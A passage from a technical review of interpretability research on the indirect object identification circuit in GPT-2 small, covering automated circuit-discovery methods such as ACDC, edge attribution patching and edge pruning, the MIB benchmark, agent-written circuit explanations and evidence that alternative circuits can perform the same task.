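The researchers next tried to find out which missing heads were responsible. They considered adding any of the model's 144 heads at a range of positions, for a total of 3,574 possible additions. They used gradients to pick out promising ones and then tested combinations of these on the training prompts, looking for the highest value of

error agreement − 8 × (loss of correct agreement beyond 0.5 percentage points) − λ × (number of added outputs)

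where λ is a small penalty for size. They also removed additions that turned out not to help. The final version has 63 extra nodes, each a head at one position, on top of the original 26.

They tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

| Agreement with the model | Original circuit | With 63 extra nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean ablation, model right | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Mean ablation, model wrong | 14.2% | 75.1% |
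| Resample ablation, model right | 91.4% | 97.7% |
| Resample ablation, model wrong | 40.9% | 60.9% |

Under mean ablation, the larger circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's errors but agrees with it on 106 fewer of the prompts it gets right, a drop of 0.41 percentage points. The net gain is 31 prompts out of 26,000, so a test that combined all the prompts would hardly detect the improvement. The results under resampling are encouraging because agreement rose on both kinds of prompt, even though the researchers chose the extra nodes using mean ablation.

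A larger circuit might reproduce more errors just because it contains more of the model, so the researchers also added random sets of nodes with a similar structure. These circuits reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. Making the circuit larger therefore helps, but much less than adding the chosen nodes.

The larger circuit might also just choose the subject more often. To test this, the researchers kept the original circuit and added a constant to the subject's logit, tuned so that correct agreement fell to the same 98.9%. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, so the extra nodes must help identify which prompts the model gets wrong. Some of their other attempts failed a similar comparison. For example, taking replacement values from prompts the model gets wrong reproduced more errors, but a simple shift toward the subject did at least as well.

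#### Two missing computations

The researchers studied the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two ways in which the added heads contribute to them. In the first, the heads bring in information about the sentence's object, such as "bone" in "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is "Sara". This information changes what the S-Inhibition Heads read from the second "Courtney". That changes the Name Movers' queries, so the Name Movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy the wrong name.

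To test this route, the researchers inserted the altered part of the S-Inhibition Heads' output into the queries of the original circuit's Name Movers, including the backup and negative ones. The original circuit then gave the wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. The heads that write the answer could therefore already produce most of these errors but weren't receiving the input that causes them.

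In another test, the researchers changed only the information the added heads read from the object's position, replacing it with what the heads would have read if the object were "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test with the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-Inhibition Heads, but some does not. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters.

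The second missing computation affects how the Name Movers find the right name. At the indirect object's position, the larger circuit includes heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10, all from the first layer. Together with later MLPs, these heads change the keys there, so a Name Mover retrieves less from the right name and a Negative Name Mover retrieves more. Both changes favor the subject. In one example, the model answers "Vanessa" when it should answer "Katie".

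Copying these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Copying the keys from either mention of the subject, or from the rest of the sentence, reproduced none. These results are direct evidence that the keys at the right name matter. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, which is 18 more than 137, at least 18 errors can arise through either route alone.

Both findings point to gaps in the three-step procedure. The procedure does not use the object being given and treats all names alike, but the model sometimes fails because of the particular object or name.

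The larger circuit still fails to reproduce a quarter of the model's errors and has more than three times as many nodes as the original. On another 5,200 new prompts, it lost 0.85 percentage points of correct agreement, exceeding the researchers' limit of 0.5. They traced these mechanisms only for one circuit and the errors that its extension recovered, and they don't claim that other circuits fail in the same way. They recommend error reproduction as a necessary test of a circuit but not a sufficient one, because a circuit could produce the same wrong name as the model for a different reason.

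## Automated searches, in GPT-2 small and in other models

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, deciding at each stage which heads to examine next. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divide this kind of project into three steps. Researchers first choose a behavior, a set of prompts and a measure of success, then decide how to split the model into nodes and edges, and finally patch activations repeatedly to remove everything the behavior doesn't need. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step because it is slow and repetitive. People still had to work out what the remaining parts do.

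### Removing edges one at a time

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), needs a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold τ. It works backwards from the output:

1. Start with every edge in the graph.
2. Take the component nearest the output and choose one of its incoming edges.
3. Replace the value on that edge with its value on the corrupted prompt, and measure how far the predictions are from the full model's.
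4. If the distance has grown by less than τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component back.

The distance is KL divergence. If G is the full graph and H is what remains of it, ACDC removes an edge when

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. However, τ only limits the damage from each removal, and thousands of small losses can add up. The order in which ACDC tests the edges also matters, because it tests each edge in a graph that has already lost others.

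On the IOI task, ACDC found a subgraph whose heads all belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit. To score the method, Conmy and colleagues converted the hand-made circuit into a list of 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total. They ran ACDC at many thresholds and plotted the share of those edges it found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for guessing.

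They compared ACDC with two older pruning methods that they adapted to find circuits. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep, and HISP ranks components using gradients. The table gives the AUC for IOI edges under three settings.

| Method | Corrupted prompts, KL divergence | Corrupted prompts, logit difference | Zero ablation, KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
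| Subnetwork Probing | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.486 |
| HISP | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.792 |

ACDC does best in the first setting, which Conmy and colleagues recommend, but performs close to chance under zero ablation. Even an AUC of 0.869 can still mean many mistakes, because so few edges belong to the circuit. Wrongly including 5% of the other edges would add about 1,570 edges, more than the hand-made circuit contains.

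The searches also tended to miss the Negative Name Movers. When a search favors a high logit difference, removing a head that opposes the right answer counts as an improvement. Even with KL divergence, which penalizes any departure from the model's predictions, ACDC recovered these heads only at very low thresholds.

### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, instead estimates the effect of each replacement from the slope of the performance measure. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge with activation e,

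estimated change in L = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where L is the performance measure, such as the logit difference, and the gradient ∂L/∂e comes from the clean run. Suppose e is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1). The activation changes by (−2, 1), so the estimated change in the logit difference is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.9.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give these estimates for every edge at once. EAP then keeps the k edges whose estimates are largest in absolute value. It can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been altered, so all the gradients there are zero.

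On the IOI task, only six edges outside the hand-made circuit had an estimated effect larger than 0.25 in either direction. Syed and colleagues tested EAP against ACDC on this task and two others, comparing years and completing Python documentation. EAP had the higher AUC on two of the three, which is surprising because it only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out.

The approximation isn't very accurate. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were only weakly related to the effects measured by real patching (R² = 0.27) and about twice as large. EAP may succeed anyway because it scores every edge in the intact model, so a mistake on one edge can't distort the scores of others. On the same task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

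A gradient describes only what happens close to the clean activation. Suppose the logit difference L rises with e until e reaches 3 and then stays flat, so L = min(e, 3). If e is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers L from 3 to 0. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, fixes this with integrated gradients. It averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted values. In the example, the gradients at 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, so the estimated effect is −5 × 0.6 = −3, which is the true effect. Of the two common versions, EAP-IG-inputs moves the model's input embeddings from clean to corrupted in steps, and EAP-IG-activations does the same to activations inside the model. The second takes longer because it repeats the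 process for each layer.

Even with integrated gradients, EAP scores each edge separately, so it can undervalue two edges that can substitute for each other.

### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, considers all the edges together. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a mask value z between 0 and 1. With corrupted prompts as the source of replacement values, the edge then carries

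z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once. One part of the objective keeps the output close to the full model's, and another pushes the masks toward zero. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1, and the edges whose mask is 1 form the circuit.

Because this is a form of training, it might assemble a working subgraph that the model doesn't normally use. Conmy and colleagues found some evidence of this risk on a different task, completing repeated text. They ran the search methods on networks with reset weights, which shouldn't contain a real circuit for the task. Subnetwork Probing, an earlier mask method, could still improve its score on these networks, mainly under zero ablation.

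Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace the corrupted activation with random noise. If h is a component's normal output,

altered output = λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the component's outputs across a batch of prompts. A λ near 1 lets the component's information through, and a λ near 0 blocks it. The training objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping only the information needed to predict something:

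loss = KL(full model, noisy model) + β × (estimate of the information kept)

The number β determines how strongly the method favors small circuits. After training, the components or edges with the highest λ form the circuit.

Bian and colleagues report that this recovered the heads of the hand-made IOI circuit better than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and attribution patching did. At the edge level, its circuits had a higher logit difference and a lower KL divergence than those of ACDC and EAP as the number of edges fell. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million edges, it outperformed EAP for circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges, or 1.3% to 3.1% of the total.

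Bian and colleagues present the lack of corrupted prompts as an advantage, since nobody has to design them. I think it is also a weakness, because noise centered on the average IOI activation, like mean ablation over IOI prompts, may preserve the information that some name has been repeated. They also needed corrupted prompts to test the finished circuits.

### Why the hand-made circuit became the yardstick

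A search algorithm always returns some circuit, and a high faithfulness score doesn't prove that it found the right parts. Researchers therefore wanted a test case where they already knew the answer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls the IOI circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because people found it by hand instead of with one of the algorithms under test, and because they described its heads by position, function and group.

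*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, continues this practice. It runs six search algorithms on GPT-2 small and compares their top heads with the published classes, to check that the code finds the right components and "not merely a high-scoring subgraph". *S^3martCirc* (2026) also tests its new search method on IOI in GPT-2 and includes the information-bottleneck method among its baselines.

Conmy, who also co-wrote the IOI study, and his colleagues warned from the start that the hand-made circuits used as the standard for comparison probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. The eight Backup Name Movers are a particular problem. They are in the circuit mainly because of what they do after a knockout, so an algorithm that studies the intact model can reasonably leave them out, but doing so lowers its score.

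A deeper objection is that the hand-made circuit and the automated ones often come from different knockouts. Miller and colleagues had shown with compiled models that a search can appear to fail only because the reference circuit assumes a different kind of ablation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* gives an example from IOI. Induction Head 5.5 ranks second among all heads when researchers patch from ABC prompts, but a standard patching score leaves all four Induction Heads out of the top 26 when they use prompts that replace a word with a similar one. A search that uses the second kind of prompt would miss the whole class of heads even if it measured the effects correctly.

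### A benchmark with fixed knockouts

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoids much of this problem by not using the hand-made circuit as the answer. It provides a fixed corrupted version of every prompt and tests all circuits by inserting activations from it. For a circuit C, it calculates f(C), the faithfulness relative to an empty circuit, from the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer. A value of 1 matches the full model. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. If k is the share of edges in circuit Cₖ, the two scores are

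CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD (circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits are from the model in either direction, so 0 is best.

*MIB* also includes a small model that its researchers trained to solve IOI with a circuit they had chosen, so they could measure how well each method recovers the known edges. The table combines results from *MIB* with those of the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The first two columns are for IOI in GPT-2 small.

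| Method | CMD | CPR | AUC on the model with a known circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.75 | – | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling (a learned mask) | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |
| Edge Pruning, starting from EAP-IG-inputs scores | 0.03 | 2.37 | – |
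| Average of that method and the three EAP versions | 0.03 | 2.43 | – |
| EAP-IG without edges whose effect changes sign | 0.02 | 1.89 | – |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across all the tasks and models in the original benchmark. The last three methods listed come from the competition. The final one recalculates the scores on different samples of prompts, drops edges that help in some samples and hurt in others, and then chooses the circuit by solving an optimization problem.

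The benchmark compares methods fairly, but it doesn't establish which knockout is right. When EAP used average activations to find its circuits, its CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.29. *MIB* notes that this is expected, since methods do better when they search with the same kind of replacement as the test.

The CMD scores near zero are also less impressive than they look, because circuit size is on a linear scale and circuits with more than half of the model's edges account for half of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% onwards would still score about 0.03. CMD therefore hardly measures performance at the size of the hand-made circuit, which has about 3% of the edges. The mixed-task circuit that Rai and colleagues found with EAP-IG, for example, has 5% of the edges and scored only 0.63 on IOI.

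The CPR scores need even more care. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' logit difference averages 2.43 times the model's, after subtracting the empty circuit's logit difference from both. Those circuits must leave out components that oppose the right answer, so they are poor descriptions of the model. They also can't be the circuits behind the CMD of 0.03, because a set of circuits with that average must have a CMD of at least 1.43. Presumably each method's edge scores produce two sets of circuits, one with the most helpful edges and one with the most influential edges, whether they help or hurt. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports a CPR of 0.97 for both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the same CMD of 0.03. These add up to 1, as we would expect if they came from a single set of circuits that never outperformed the model.

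Exact patching had one of the best CMD scores on GPT-2 small, but in a different model it did worse than guessing when used to find the known circuit. *MIB* suggests that it did poorly there because it was too slow to run on many examples. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a faithful set of edges is the mechanism.

### Agents that explain circuits

All of these algorithms find components without explaining them. Haklay and colleagues studied whether an AI agent could explain them. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 a list of the components in a published circuit and 20 example prompts. For each component, Claude could examine attention patterns, patch activations, and convert the component's output into predicted words. It proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, designed experiments to test them, and repeated this until it settled on an explanation, using about 14 tool calls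 per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched those in the original paper.

Across six circuits, including IOI in GPT-2 small, the agent came fairly close to the human explanations but usually didn't match them perfectly. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered once, did about as well. When Haklay and colleagues applied their weight-swapping test to IOI, the average silhouette score was 0.03 for the agent's groups, −0.08 for the simpler system's, and 0.21 for the published classes.

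The comparison with published work is seriously flawed because that work was in the models' training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without web access or experiments. It correctly listed the three Name Movers, four S-Inhibition Heads, four Induction Heads and two Previous Token Heads. It also named all three Duplicate Token Heads, but added 1.4, which isn't in the circuit, and 2.2, which is a Previous Token Head. Its notes wrongly give the repeated name as the right answer; the right answer is the name that appears once. The printed answer has no entry for the Negative or Backup Name Movers, although Haklay and colleagues say Claude recalled all the functional roles.

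GPT-5's version contains more errors. It credits the work to Anthropic, leaves out Name Mover 10.0 and lists 7.6 as an S-Inhibition Head. It calls 0.1 and 0.10 Previous Token Heads, although they detect duplicates. It says head 10.7 suppresses the subject, but that head lowers the logit of the correct name. Since GPT-5 was the judge, its memory of the circuit could also have affected the scores.

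To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results. Accuracy on IOI changed little until noise made up about 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The drop suggests that Claude wasn't only reciting the paper, because then the noise shouldn't have mattered. But its good performance at moderate noise levels could come either from memory or from patterns still visible in the data.

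Better tests need circuits that no famous paper has explained. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds its benchmark for agents on InterpBench, a collection of models trained to contain known circuits.

### The same task in other models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues reproduced the main IOI findings in GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. This is evidence that the circuit is not peculiar to GPT-2 small. They also studied a task called Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the color of the pencil.

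The IOI and Colored Objects circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. In Colored Objects, early heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list, middle heads gather information about the question, and late heads copy a color to the output. The repeated object is the one to look up, whereas the repeated name in IOI is the one to avoid. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four middle heads to make the Colored Objects circuit work more like the IOI circuit, accuracy on Colored Objects rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap alone, because they used knowledge of one circuit to change the model's behavior on another task.

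Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed IOI and other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same types of heads appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Later in training, individual heads sometimes lost their function and other heads took it over, but the overall algorithm remained.

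How closely the mechanisms match depends on how accurately the labels describe the heads. Tigges and colleagues labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a Previous Token Head in the IOI circuit. When Haklay and colleagues checked this head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A head can behave differently on IOI prompts than on other text, but if so, two circuits with the same labels may be less alike than they seem.

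There is less evidence for more recent transformers. *MIB* includes IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, where EAP-IG-inputs has CMD scores between 0.01 and 0.04. These low scores mean that the method ranks edges well, but the edges may not implement the same steps as in GPT-2 small. *MIB* tested the token and position signals only in the heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, and left finding the corresponding heads in the other models to future work. One competition entry, which scores whole paths instead of edges, did much worse on Qwen (a CMD of 0.57) than on GPT-2 small (0.02).

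Outside transformers, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) partly worked out how Mamba-370M solves the task, in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*. Mamba has no attention heads and instead passes information along the text through a running state that it updates at each token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that layer 39 is a bottleneck for the task, where the model shifts information about each name forward by one position and stores the names linearly in its state. They also adapted EAP to find a circuit in the model. The search methods therefore work on a different architecture, but the 26-head account doesn't apply directly to Mamba because it describes where heads attend.

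### Graphs of learned features

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) changes the nodes of the circuit rather than the search method. It trains a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and uses these features as nodes. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In Sawant and Krejčí's example of a text about Michael Jordan, a feature for his name and a feature for sport combine into one for a discussion of basketball.

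The result is called an attribution graph, and it describes a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the input tokens, the possible output tokens and "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. To calculate the edges, the method holds the attention patterns and layer norm scales at the values they had on that prompt. Each feature's direct effect on a later one is then linear, so

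edge weight = activation of the first feature × its linear effect on the second

and researchers can calculate every edge without knocking anything out. They then remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. Interventions come afterwards, as a check. Researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. This check matters because the graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute could reach the same output in a different way.

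Holding the attention patterns fixed is a major limitation for a task like IOI. A graph for the Mary and John sentence could show that information about "Mary" reaches the last position and raises the logit of "Mary", but not why the Name Movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John", which is the main thing Wang and colleagues' circuit explains.

Anthropic addressed this later in 2025 in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If a head's query and key are each approximately a sum of contributions from features, the attention score is approximately a sum over pairs:

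attention score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ (query contribution of feature i) · (key contribution of feature j)

Researchers can then look for the pairs that make a head attend to one word over another. Franco and colleagues addressed a similar question without a transcoder by tracing signals in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* returns to using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes, which avoids the errors a substitute network introduces.

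## Different circuits for the same task

More than one circuit could pass all the tests described so far. A search algorithm returns one subgraph per run and does not show whether another would have scored as well. Several researchers have therefore taken a circuit that works and looked for a different one that performs the same task.

### The smallest example

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small network in which faithfulness can't pick out one circuit. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy X, and the output is A OR B. A candidate circuit keeps some of the components and sets the others to 0.

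| Candidate | Output for X = 0 and X = 1 | Output for X = 0 with A forced to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B forced to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full network | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three candidates match the network perfectly on normal inputs, so collecting more of those inputs wouldn't help. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because "A only" and "B only" are the same size, and no rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie. Worse, choosing the smallest would also exclude the only candidate that contains everything the network uses.

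Forcing single components to chosen values does distinguish the circuits. With A forced to 1, the network outputs 1 for every input, but the circuit without A still outputs X. Only the circuit with both components always matches the network's output. Wang and colleagues' completeness test can rule out the one-component circuits for a similar reason.

This was easy because we knew where the two pathways were. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that in a large network, two pathways may substitute for each other on some inputs but not others, and that finding interventions that separate them is an open problem.

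Méloux and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the problem extends beyond such a contrived case. They trained small networks on toy tasks and listed every candidate explanation. According to Yavuz's summary, several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Requiring circuits to be both faithful and minimal still left many incompatible ones.

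Listing every circuit in a language model is impossible, but Yavuz tested every subset of neurons within groups of 12. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose first step gives Simba and whose second gives the answer, Scar. For each of the 4,096 subsets, Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from a question about the first step alone. Often, two subsets with no neuron in common could each make the model prefer the first step's answer to the right one. Among the questions where replacing all 12 neurons had that effect, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

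Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident in its answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more confident), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. The experiment also measures ways to change an answer, and there may be many ways to disturb a single mechanism.

### A search that avoids its earlier answers

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the most direct search for alternatives to an IOI circuit. (This is not the group that studied OR structures and completeness.) They used DiscoGP, which learns which edges to keep, like Edge Pruning, but sets every other edge to zero, so the circuit has to work without average or borrowed activations. They call a subgraph that can do this a "sheaf".

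DiscoGP rewards a circuit for getting the task right, for being small, and for leaving behind a model that can't do the task. To find a rival, Chen, Jin and colleagues added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits:

loss = task error + λₛ × size + λ_c × incompleteness + λₒ × overlap

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in earlier circuits

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, lₑ is the score the search learns for edge e, and σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. A number near 1 means the search is likely to keep the edge. The λs set the weight of each term.

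| Search on IOI in GPT-2 small | Edges per circuit | Accuracy | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two circuits, with the penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 100% and 100% | 96 | 2,351 |
| 20 runs, without the penalty | 987 on average | 99.95% on average | 20 | 6,560 |
| 20 runs, with the penalty | 929 on average | 99.59% on average | 11 | 7,382 |

The two circuits in the first row share only 4.1% of their combined edges, which Chen, Jin and colleagues call close to chance. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. These circuits share about twice as many, but the overlap is still very low. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random starting points shared 18.5%.

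The same search found pairs of circuits for several grammar tasks and for completing Python documentation. The circuits in each pair shared 5% to 11% of their edges and scored between 91% and 100%. In Pythia-160M, the circuits from 20 IOI runs with the penalty had 39 edges in common, but they were less accurate, averaging about 80%.

The two IOI circuits overlap much more in their nodes than in their edges. They share 64% of their combined nodes, and each uses around 70% of the model's nodes because the method minimizes edges rather than nodes. Each circuit is a sparse set of edges connecting most of the model's nodes, so neither is a small group of heads that could replace the one in Wang and colleagues' account.

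Removing one circuit (A) from the model leaves in place 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the other (B), along with most of the rest of the model. B alone scores 100%, but the model without A scores 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. B therefore does not take over when A is removed, either because it needs the 96 edges it shares with A or because the rest of the model interferes with it. Removing A but keeping the shared edges would help to distinguish these explanations, but Chen, Jin and colleagues do not report that test.

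The shrinking intersection over 20 runs can also support the existence of a common core, although the paper takes it as evidence against one. Each run kept about 3% of the model's edges, so if the choices had been random, there would have been practically no chance of even one edge appearing in all 20 circuits. Eleven edges did, even though the penalty discouraged the search from reusing them. With everything except those 11 edges set to zero, the model still chose the right name on more than 90% of prompts.

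### A circuit with three edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues then searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest subgraph that still worked. They found one with three edges, in a single chain:

input → MLP0 → value of head 10.7 → output

The chain chooses the right name on 86.7% of prompts. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which normally lowers the logit of the right answer. The chain also leaves out all the Name Movers, S-Inhibition Heads, and heads that detect repeated names.

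The paper doesn't explain why it works. The following explanation is an inference from other researchers' findings about head 10.7, and nobody has tested it here.

1. No edge leads into the head's query or key, so they contain no information about the prompt and are the same at every position. The head therefore attends equally to every token.
2. The value input is MLP0's version of each token, so the head can still tell which words it is reading.
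3. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, as McDougall and colleagues found.
4. The subject's name appears twice and the indirect object's name once, so the subject gets twice as much attention and usually loses more.

If the prompt has n tokens, and c is how much the head would lower a name's logit with all its attention on one mention of that name, then roughly

logit difference ≈ (2c_S − c_IO) / n

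This ignores the effects of other words and the final rescaling by layer norm. It is positive unless the head suppresses the IO name more than twice as strongly as the S name. Such cases could account for some of the errors. If this explanation is right, the circuit only counts how many times each name is mentioned.

The three-edge circuit would then get its score from a behavior that head 10.7 doesn't show in the intact model, where the head attends mainly to the indirect object. A simple test would be to add a second mention of the indirect object to each prompt. If the circuit counts mentions, its accuracy should drop to about chance, whereas the full model still ranks the right name higher on most of these prompts.

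#### Is any of the three edges necessary?

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even this three-edge core contains no essential edges. In one test, they removed some of the three edges from the full model and left all other edges active.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

These figures are hard to explain. The edges form a chain, so once one is removed, removing another shouldn't affect that route. Removing the edge from the input to MLP0 could do wider damage, because it also affects everything else that MLP0 feeds. But the accuracy also falls to 31.6% when the two removed edges are those into head 10.7's value and from the head to the output. Removing these two edges disrupts the head less than deleting it would. When Wang and colleagues patched the head's direct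 route to the logits, the logit difference rose.

The appendix has no further results on this ablation, and the paper doesn't discuss why the second removal has such a large effect. An accuracy of 31% is well below chance, so the damaged model predicts the wrong name more often than the right one. Until someone repeats the test, this ablation is weak evidence about which edges are necessary for the task.

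It also doesn't show that the edges are unnecessary within the three-edge circuit. They are that circuit's only route from input to output, so removing any of them leaves it unable to distinguish the names.

The other argument, from Chen, Jin and colleagues, is that the three edges seem essential only because researchers treat IOI as one task, despite its two name orders, ABBA and BABA. When the team removed the edges from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they banned the edges from the start, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when the prompts were all ABBA or all BABA, it found accurate circuits without the three edges, each using less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

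However, splitting the prompts makes the task much easier, because a circuit can then succeed by always favoring the first name, or always the second, without identifying which name is repeated. The three edges are used to identify the repeated name, so the new circuits may lack them because the split prompts don't require that step.

### What accuracy under zero ablation leaves open

These tests count a prompt as correct if the right name has a higher probability than the wrong one, by any margin. Suppose that 36 components each add 0.1 to the logit difference, for a total of 3.6. Any ten of them would give a logit difference of 1.0 and an accuracy of 100%. Two non-overlapping groups of ten would therefore both pass, although each is only part of one mechanism and recovers 28% of the logit difference. Both would fail Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test.

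Chen, Jin and colleagues also used only prompts that the full model gets right, so their tests can't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors.

Zero ablation prevents information from entering the circuit through the replacement values, so a circuit that passes can rank the names by itself. But the search can also select edges that work only in the abnormal state the zeros create, as may have happened with the three-edge circuit.

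Zero ablation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chen, Jin and colleagues found instability with other methods as well:

- ACDC examines the heads in each layer in numerical order, which has no particular meaning. They changed only this order and kept the same threshold. With replacement values from other prompts, the circuits had 353 edges on average. They had 174 in common and 608 between them.
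- EAP gave different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.
- Edge Pruning gave different circuits from different random starts. How different depended on the goal of the search.

The Edge Pruning result is the most informative of these. When the circuits only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their edges. When they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%. Average accuracy was similar, at 98.7% and 97.0%. Chen, Jin and colleagues suggest that the stricter goal makes the search look stable by forcing it to keep edges unrelated to the task. But we would also expect the greater overlap from the OR example, where a stricter requirement eliminated some of the candidate circuits.

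The experiments are therefore good evidence that a small, accurate subgraph need not be unique, even if the model fails without it. They are much weaker evidence that GPT-2 small contains two separate mechanisms for IOI, and they don't show that another subgraph could match the 26-head circuit on logit difference under mean ablation.

### An argument from counting

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits, the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, which uses the pigeonhole principle. For example, ten different whole numbers between 1 and 100 have 1,023 non-empty subsets, but no subset can add up to more than 1,000, so two different subsets must have the same sum.

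For circuits, the numbers are each component's contributions to the outputs, which the proof treats as adding up linearly. Suppose there are E components, a circuit contains s of them, and none changes any output by more than B. If the researcher tracks D outputs and treats differences smaller than δ as unimportant, two circuits must have nearly the same effect whenever

(number of ways to choose s components from E) > (2sB/δ + 1)^D

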